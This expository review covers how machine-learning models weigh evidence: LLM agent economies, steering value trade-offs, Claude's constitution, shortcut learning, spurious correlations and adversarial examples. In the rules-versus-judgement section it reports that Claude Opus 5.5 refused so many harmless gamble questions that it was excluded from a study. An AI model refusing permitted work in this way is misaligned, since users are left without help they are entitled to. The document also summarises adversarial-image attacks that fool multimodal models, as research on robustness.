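In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) studied how groups of models respond to competing incentives. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position 12 gave a reward of 12g, and the reward fell by g for each step away from it. Position 0, which the experimenter wanted the agents to choose, gave a separate bonus of γ. Agents also got a small extra reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian was testing a theory in which the group's average position shifts gradually as g and γ change.

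Instead, the outcome switched abruptly from one end to the other. In the three conditions where γ was greater than 12g, all 20 agents settled at position 0 in every run. Where 12g was greater, they usually gathered at or near position 12. When the two values were close, chance could decide the outcome. With γ = 6 and 12g = 8.4, seven groups settled between positions 10 and 15, while an eighth settled almost exactly at 0.

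Qian concludes that interventions in such groups either switch them from one state to another or have no effect. But the payments largely explain the jump. Position 6, for example, pays 6g, which is always less than the 12g available at position 12, so agents would have earned less by responding gradually. The split between groups in identical conditions is stronger evidence of unpredictability, although it comes from a single model in a small artificial game.

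### Telling a model what to weigh

Users who dislike how a model weighs considerations can try telling it which weights to use. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical decisions. For each patient, a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked the model for the probability p that the patient had the disease. They then estimated the weights on avoiding a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions.

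Suppose the loss is 1 for diagnosing a disease that is absent, 4 for ruling out one that is present, and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The decision with the lowest expected loss is to rule the disease out if p is below 0.125, diagnose it if p is above 0.5, and defer in between. This decision changes abruptly at two values of p, even though the expected losses change gradually.

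The study covered Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. The estimated costs reproduced between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions, while the models' stated costs reproduced only 24% to 60%. Agreement with the estimated costs can be easy to achieve, because some models deferred almost every time in some settings.

Adding the model's own probability estimate to the question raised agreement with the estimated costs to between 85% and 100%, but it also changed those costs and made the models less willing to defer. A model that weighed the considerations consistently should not have reacted this way, since its own estimate gave it no new evidence about the patient.

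Stating the desired costs in the question usually moved the model's estimated costs in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's estimated costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, found that models can overreact to instructions. The models chose what a person would say about a friend's cake, poem or presentation, given the person's private rating of one to five stars. Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" is kinder than calling it "terrible", but less informative. The researchers fitted weights for being informative, being kind and how the speaker wanted to come across. Telling the models to be informative or kind moved the weights as expected, but further than the same instructions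 move them in people.

The same researchers tracked the weights of smaller open models during training on preferred answers. The weights changed most in the first quarter of this training. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the preference data or training method did.

### Rules and judgement in Claude's constitution

Developers also have to decide how much weighing to leave to the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, distinguishes between encouraging a model to follow clear rules and decision procedures and cultivating judgement and values that it applies in context. Anthropic relies mainly on judgement, though it acknowledges that rules have benefits, such as making it clearer in advance how the model should behave.

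Anthropic's reason is that its models will face situations no one has foreseen. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models therefore need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic also believes that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. Its earlier approach relied on a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, while the new document explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes.

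The constitution keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, gives the example of a ban on helping with biological weapons. Other factors cannot offset this rule, so a persuasive argument or a large benefit elsewhere should not make the model more willing to help.

Firm rules and judgement can both fail. A model may learn a firm rule only in part, as Bench-Capon's networks did, unless its training includes cases that only just break the rule. A safeguard can also block harmless requests. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so many of the gambles in their tests. Its refusals seemed to depend more on the wording of the question than on the decision itself. A model that uses judgement can give weight to things that should not matter, as when a gift card made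 models choose more expensive products.

To test directly which approach generalises better, researchers could train one copy of a model on rules and another on the reasons behind those rules, using the same example cases for both. They would then compare the two copies in situations that neither the rules nor the examples covered.

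## Distribution shift and reliance on a single factor

A network can fit its training data with a simple function by relying on one factor and ignoring the others. Researchers call that factor a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but not in other conditions, where the network may then work poorly. The weather in the tank legend is an example. A preference for simple functions favours the shortcut when it is simpler than the factors that matter, and the usual loss function for yes-or-no answers can strengthen that preference.

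### How an easy factor slows the learning of a harder one

Suppose a bank codes repayment as y = 1 and default as y = −1. In its records, everyone who applied at the city branch had low debt and repaid, while everyone who applied at the harbour branch had high debt and defaulted. The model receives a branch signal, x₁ = 3y, and a debt signal, x₂ = y, so the branch signal is three times as large. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and

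m = y × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = 3w₁ + w₂

is positive when the score points to the right outcome. The logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)). With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent adds 3η / (1 + e^m) to w₁ and η / (1 + e^m) to w₂. The fraction they share, 1 / (1 + e^m), is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome.

Both weights start at 0, where this fraction is 0.5. w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂, so the weights eventually reach 1.5 and 0.5. At that point m = 5, the fraction is 0.0067, and w₂ grows at about 1% of its original speed. In the same time, w₂ would have reached 2.6 if debt had been the only signal, or 1.7 if the branch signal had been no larger than the debt signal.

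Now someone with low debt applies at the harbour branch. The score is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the model predicts a 2% chance of repayment. The model still adds both factors, but the debt signal would have to be nine times as large to offset the branch.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where a frequent feature slowed the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave a more general proof for extremely wide networks with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. When two features are coupled, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. With the squared error used in the earlier kernel calculation, the error along each pattern shrank independently of the others. Logistic loss links the patterns because an example contributes little to further learning once it is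 classified correctly by a wide margin.

A slight change in the data can make a network rely on a single factor. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the crescents, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, other network designs and several standard remedies did not restore the curved boundary.

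Examples that break the pattern can restore the missing gradient. If the bank's records had included a harbour-branch borrower with low debt who repaid, that borrower would have had m = −4 and a fraction of 0.98, about 147 times an ordinary borrower's. Bench-Capon's single-failure claims probably helped for a similar reason.

Another remedy is to penalise large scores, so that the network never becomes confident enough to stop learning. *Gradient Starvation* tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and wrong labels limited the best possible accuracy to 75%. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty and 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The penalised network still used colour, but less confidently, so the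 digit's shape could outweigh it. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using images from the test conditions, which a developer would not normally have. They also note that ignoring weak features can be useful, because it makes a network less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

### Networks that used only the simplest factor

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which they knew how simple each factor was. One data set had one simple factor and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the answer perfectly. A single threshold on the simple factor separated the two answers, but each complex factor required four thresholds because the answer alternated across five bands.

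The researchers tested what trained networks relied on by shuffling a factor's values among the test cases, which removes its connection to the answer. Shuffling the simple factor reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex factors had no effect, and the result was the same with 249 complex factors. The networks did not use the other factors even to break ties, as a lexicographic rule would.

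The networks still preferred the simple factor when it was less predictive than the complex ones. In another data set, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple factor, but 100% using any one of the complex factors, which now had seven bands each. The networks scored about 95% and ignored the complex factors. When the researchers removed the simple factor, the same kinds of network reached 100% with the same number of examples. Including a useful but imperfect factor therefore made the networks less accurate, even without distribution shift.

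Shah and colleagues also joined images of digits to images of vehicles, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could identify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle images alone.

These data sets are artificial, and the researchers only conjectured that the result holds more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that partly artificial images were used because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

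### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created a test that many later studies have used. They placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds and trained a network to identify the type of bird. Most training images had a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 showed a waterbird on land.

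After ordinary training, the network classified every training image correctly. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. The average can stay high despite this because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training mix, so a network that misclassified all of them could still average almost 99%.

Two methods that usually reduce overfitting made the problem worse. Worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% with early stopping, while average accuracy stayed above 93%. A network that can't fit every example gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rare ones. Training the network instead to reduce the loss of whichever group was doing worst raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and 86.0% with the same two methods. This training requires someone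 to identify the groups and label every training image with its group.

### Retraining only the last layer

The network might have failed because it never learned to recognise birds, or because it recognised them but gave the background too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) distinguished between these explanations. A network's last layer is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. The researchers kept the earlier layers fixed and replaced the last one with a layer fitted by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

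The table shows accuracy in per cent on four tasks. In the averages, each group counts according to its share of the training data.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Retrained: average | Retrained: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 98.1 | 74.9 | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Blond hair; gender | 95.3 | 46.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |
| Whether two sentences conflict; words such as "never" | 82.8 | 65.9 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
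| Toxic comments; mentions of groups such as Christians | 92.1 | 55.6 | 87.2 | 70.1 |

The earlier layers therefore represented much of the neglected information. Even a network trained only on images with matching backgrounds scored 94% in its worst group when the birds appeared on plain grey, compared with 38.4% on ordinary backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird adds +2 to the "waterbird" score and a land background adds −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird", but halving the background's weight would raise the total to +0.5 and correct the answer. The Waterbirds network was thus compensatory, and it failed because its weights suited only the mix of birds and backgrounds in its training data.

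This doesn't explain every failure. The bird network had already trained on a large collection of other photographs, which may have taught it to recognise birds, so the researchers also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. A new last layer identified the vehicle nearly as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it always matched. On another task, ordinary training images had taught a network to rely on texture more than shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a new last layer raised the share of choices based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training the whole network on images with altered textures raised it to 81.4%.

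Retraining also requires examples that break the shortcut, so someone has to know what the shortcut is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several corrections, including last-layer retraining, mostly with two examples from each rare group. Two examples were often too few to represent a group. The study also used them to choose between corrected models. A model could classify both correctly by chance, so accuracy in these checks was much higher than in the final test.

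### Accuracy before and after a shift

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy under distribution shift follows a much more regular pattern than shortcuts might suggest. Two equally accurate models could rely on different factors, which might be expected to make their accuracy on shifted data unpredictable. The study trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data. The shifts included new collections of everyday images, satellite photographs from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

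The researchers converted each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, where 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, a straight line related accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it, and usually explained between 88% and 99.7% of the variation between models. Suppose a shift lowers every position by 0.5. A model at 97.7% then falls to 93.3%, and one at 84.1% falls to 69.1%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead and neither falls unexpectedly far. The tabular benchmark TableShift later showed a similar but looser relation.

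The pattern had exceptions. On images of breast-tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had predicted this kind of disagreement on new cases. For wildlife photographs, the line explained 88% of the variation among pretrained models but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

The studies also compare many models under one fixed shift, so they do not show how a single model's accuracy changes as a shift becomes more severe.

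### Failures that the average hides

A model's average accuracy can decline gradually even if it fails badly on one group. Suppose a bird classifier is right 60% of the time on waterbirds on land and 98% of the time on everything else. If waterbirds on land increase from 1% of the images to 10% and then 50%, its average accuracy falls from 97.6% to 94.2% and then 79%. The decline is gradual because the share of these images grows gradually. The classifier may still reverse its answer for a particular waterbird when the background changes from water to land.

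In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to look for such groups inside standard tests. It searched the shifted data for examples on which models with higher original accuracy tended to do worse. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. Models with higher original accuracy did worse on groups that included patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs.

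These subsets covered about half of the data in a test on toxic comments, a quarter in one on wildlife photographs and 6% in one on sketches. In the wildlife test, many of the selected photographs showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras.

An algorithm that searches for a bad subset might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models not used in the search. Random subsets showed the usual positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples showed almost none, so the selected examples were not simply the hardest.

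But a negative correlation can come with only a small loss. Suppose model A scores 70% on three quarters of the shifted images and 40% on the rest, while model B, which has higher original accuracy, scores 68% and 80%. B is worse on most of the images, but only by two points, and its overall accuracy is 71%, compared with 62.5% for A. The X-ray result therefore shows that improvement on familiar data often fails to carry over, but it doesn't show how much accuracy drops for patients in the subset.

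Other researchers have found negative correlations without searching for subsets. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported them on multiple real-world data sets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce them.

Shortcuts also make it harder to predict a model's accuracy in new conditions without labelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods fail when a strong shortcut defines the groups, but did not fail in this way when the researchers grouped the data by type of object. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will work for its patients therefore needs labelled cases from each important group.

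### Why a less accurate solution can win

Shah and colleagues' networks learned a solution with 95% accuracy when one with 100% accuracy was available. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a Bayesian argument for why something like this might happen. The argument replaces gradient descent with a calculation of how probable each setting of the weights is, given n training examples. Let u be a simple solution with a slightly higher loss and v a complex solution with a lower loss. The probability of the region around each solution depends on how well its weights fit the examples and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. A complex solution needs more precise weights, so fewer nearby settings fit almost as well.

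The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this need for precision. For large n, the probability of a region is roughly proportional to e^(−nℓ) × n^(−λ), where ℓ is the average loss. Comparing the two regions gives

log (probability of u / probability of v) ≈ −n × (ℓ_u − ℓ_v) + (λ_v − λ_u) × log n

The first term favours the accurate solution and grows in proportion to n. The second favours the simple one and grows only as log n. The simple solution is therefore more probable as long as

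n / log n < (λ_v − λ_u) / (ℓ_u − ℓ_v)

Suppose u is a shortcut that fails on 1% of the training examples, with an extra loss of 1 on each, so its average loss is 0.01 higher. If the difference in λ is 10, the limit is 1,000, and the shortcut wins until there are about 9,100 examples, including 91 exceptions. If it fails on only 0.1% of examples, it wins until there are about 117,000, including 117 exceptions. In this example, the number of exceptions matters much more than the total amount of data. This suggests why a network trained on a large data set can still rely on a shortcut.

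Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in the argument. The formula describes Bayesian probabilities, but gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable weights. They suggest that more training steps may act like more examples, so that a network reaches the simple solution before the accurate one. They cite 2025 work by Carroll and others, who trained transformers to infer a straight-line relation from examples. Those networks first approached a simple solution and later a complex one, but it was the simple solution that worked on new problems. The complex one had memorised the training problems. The formula can explain why training might tend towards a simpler solution, but whether that solution is a harmful shortcut or the general rule depends on the task.

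### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Large pretrained models were trained on far more varied data than the networks in these early experiments, including more exceptions to any particular shortcut. But *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns from real tasks to test 15 large models that answer questions about images, and even the best often relied on these patterns.

Text models can use a sentence's grammatical structure as a shortcut. For example, if most training questions about geography have the same structure, a model may treat that structure as a sign of the topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models relied on such links and performed worse when a familiar structure appeared with a different topic. The evidence for GPT-4o and Llama 4 is weaker because the researchers could not confirm what those models had trained on. They did not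 test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Scale alone may not remove the problem. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied how strongly misleading associations in training text, such as between surname and nationality, predicted the answer. These associations produced errors that persisted in larger models. As in the loan example, a strong shortcut made the models confident even when they were wrong. Because the models repeated the errors consistently and with high confidence, methods that look for low confidence or contradictory answers missed them.

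These studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how often the newest models rely on shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes such reliance as common across machine-learning benchmarks, with examples from images, text and medical records. However, it draws on earlier research.

SpuriVerse also fine-tuned models on artificial examples that broke some of the misleading patterns. The models then did better on misleading patterns they had not seen in this training, which suggests that they had learned to consider more of the image instead of just avoiding particular mistakes. However, their overall performance fell. Last-layer retraining also lowered overall performance on all four tasks in the table, because a shortcut is useful evidence wherever it still holds.

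## Small input changes that flip the answer

A network can misclassify an image that looks identical to one it has classified correctly. Small changes to many pixels at once are enough to cause the error. Such adversarial examples can occur even if the network responds smoothly, with only a small change in output for each pixel, because an image has thousands of pixels and small effects can add up.

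Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and every input changes by 0.01. A single change moves the score by only 0.001. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the effects point the same way and the score rises by

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by

√1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

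The aligned change therefore moves an input's score from −0.5 to 0.5, which switches the answer from no to yes. Random changes of the same size would almost never do this, so testing with random noise does not reveal the weakness.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they are too close to linear. Earlier accounts had blamed extreme nonlinearity in deep networks. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, changing each input by ε can move the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs. Deep networks behave similarly because designers choose units such as ReLU, which are close to linear, to make training easy.

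Their argument led to a quick way of finding adversarial examples. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The fast gradient sign method instead uses the gradient with respect to the inputs, and moves each input a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss:

altered x = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss)

The researchers tried this on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, on a pixel brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits easily. A logistic regression that separated threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the altered images. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on randomly altered digits hardly helped. Two networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the deliberately altered images.

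The linear explanation is incomplete. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. In the example above, a change of 1.0 would not flip the answer if typical scores were 25 or −25. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks are linear over such small changes and found that the original and altered images lay on different linear pieces of the function. The function also had more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic still shows how tiny changes can add up, but not why training produces networks whose answers those changes can flip.

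Geometry may partly explain why small changes can flip the answer. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions and a model gets 1% of them wrong, the errors are furthest from the other inputs when they form one round cap. Even then, a typical input is only about 0.07 from an error, while two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound of this kind for a simple artificial data set, and the networks they trained came close to it. On such data, a model's errors can be far from typical inputs only if it makes extremely few of them. Real images are not spread so evenly, so the result may not apply to them.

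### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right answer, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an adversary is allowed to make. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness. If a faint texture helps to distinguish cats from dogs, a network will use it, even though a change too small for people to see can make that texture indicate the wrong animal.

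To test this, the researchers slightly altered every training image so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labelled the image with the network's wrong answer. For example, they changed a picture of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

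The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large set of photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

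Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because, if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible animal will call real dogs cats. The new networks could do well only by learning something from the faint alterations that also holds in ordinary images. With random labels, the networks may learn a little from the visible content, but a separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

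The 1,000-input example shows how such features can make a model both accurate and fragile. Suppose each input averages 0.005 when the right answer is yes and −0.005 when it is no, and varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 0.08. The sign of a single input matches the right answer only 52.5% of the time. The model's score, which is the sum of all 1,000 inputs with each weighted by 0.1, has the right sign 97.6% of the time. But if an adversary shifts every input by 0.01 against the right answer, which is only an eighth of the standard deviation, the average score when the answer is yes falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and accuracy falls to 2.4%. This happens even though the weights are the best ones for ordinary cases.

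This account also helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar data learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images by training on adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and argues for treating them separately.

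A newer explanation is that networks store features in superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If two units store three features as directions 120 degrees apart, strengthening one feature by 1 lowers the network's reading of each of the others by 0.5. An adversary can exploit many such overlaps at once. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in artificial settings that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and that the most damaging input changes matched those predicted from the overlaps. It presents superposition as a complement to other explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause, but also says that no explanation is widely accepted.

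### Robust networks that training does not find

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and data in k well-separated clusters, each labeled yes or no.

A robust network for this problem needs only one unit per cluster. Each unit has a threshold that keeps it at zero for inputs from other clusters. Near any given input, the output therefore depends on only one direction, and flipping the answer takes a large change, proportional to √d, where d is the input dimension.

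If gradient descent reaches a small enough loss, the network classifies new cases accurately but responds to the directions of all k clusters at once. When both labels have a fair share of the clusters, an adversary can flip the answer by pushing the input slightly along every direction. The change needed is proportional to √(d/k), so with 100 times as many clusters it is a tenth as large. The same change, with its sign reversed for the opposite label, works on nearly every input and on every network that this training can reach.

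Adding more units does not prevent this. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and neatly separated clusters, so it doesn't establish that large image networks fail for the same reason. It does show that a network can be accurate on new cases without being robust. In this setting, adding up every influence in proportion makes a network fragile. The robust network has sharper internal conditions, because its thresholds shut out small influences from irrelevant directions.

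Size matters in another way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters (adjustable numbers) than merely fitting it. For n training examples with d inputs each, and a network with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant L has to be at least roughly

L ≥ √(nd / p)

if constants and logarithmic factors are left out. Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters, but keeping L near 1 takes about n × d. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, a network with 60,000 parameters has a bound of 28, and one with 47 million has a bound of 1. Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters.

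The bound holds because a smooth function of many inputs is close to its average almost everywhere. Its chance of matching n random yes-or-no labels is therefore small, at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

The theorem applies when the labels contain noise and the network fits the training data with error below the noise level. Stopping training earlier could avoid the problem. Bubeck and Sellke also assume that the inputs come from distributions on which smooth functions stay close to their averages. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker bound, √(n/p), for any data within a limited range. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes several assumptions, including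 that the examples are independent.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust network for ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They called this reasoning highly speculative, partly because nobody knows how many of an image's dimensions matter. Their theorem also gives only a minimum number of parameters, and Frei and colleagues showed that a network with ample parameters can still end up fragile.

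### Training against the worst change

If ordinary training rewards fragile features, a designer can change what training rewards. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part searches for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on each example. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) solves the inner problem with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps towards a higher loss and moves the image back within the allowed limit whenever a step exceeds it. The outer part is then an ordinary training step on the altered image.

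In the 1,000-input example, the worst change shifts an input's average from 0.005 in the right direction to 0.005 in the wrong direction, so adversarial training lowers its weight. Suppose there is also one feature that is right 90% of the time and that small changes cannot affect. A network that relies on it alone scores 90% with or without an attack, but loses at least 7.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy by ignoring the information in the 1,000 faint inputs.

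Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler form of it on images of digits and cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% on altered images and from 0.94% to 0.84% on ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues describe problems for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust network exists, but only adversarial training finds it.

On photographs, though, adversarial training usually makes networks substantially less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Among networks of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered this accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task. The most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images, and 75.3% under attacks that could change each pixel by up to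 8 steps on a scale of 255. The best ordinary network reached 99.5% on unaltered images. The robust networks in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

Larger networks and more data improve accuracy under attack, but slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% on the same test with 300 million artificial training images. They predicted from the trend across many networks that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. They also estimated from a small study that people would score about 90%, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer looked like their original class. Errors on the last 10% of images may therefore be faults in the test rather than in the networks, so 90% is a more sensible target than 100%. They calculated that matching people with existing methods would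 take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

Resisting attacks is harder on ImageNet. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, examined four strong adversarially trained networks. The best two correctly classified 79% and 80% of ordinary images, and 60% and 62% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 4 steps.

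The researchers also tested whether robust networks classify images as people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures that a robust network and another network classified differently, such as one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The four networks predicted individual choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted them 85% to 87% of the time.

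The networks' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because the two networks disagree about every picture and exactly one of them can match a person's choice. The result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. In a better test, 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So a network can resist tiny changes without drawing its boundaries where people do.

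Newer models that combine images and text remain vulnerable to altered images. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), such images cut one model's accuracy on a visual test from 72% to 0.33% and another's from 42% to 8.67%. The attacks used full access to the models' weights, but commercial models can fail without such access. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

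### Easy questions, asked more than once

Users may unintentionally change a language model's answer by rewording a question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen3-8B, a small model, using multiple-choice mathematics problems that were each reworded seven times without changing the meaning. On an easy problem about ratios, the model answered all seven rewordings correctly. On a hard one about complex numbers, it answered the original correctly but only two of the seven rewordings. These flips may occur because the model is close to undecided, just as a small change in income matters most to an applicant near the bank's cutoff.

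Even the strongest models are inconsistent on some questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

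The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variations, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. Yet all five solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the ability but did not apply it every time.

The lower figure does not by itself show that the variations caused the errors. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time, so some inconsistency would appear even if the wording never changed. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

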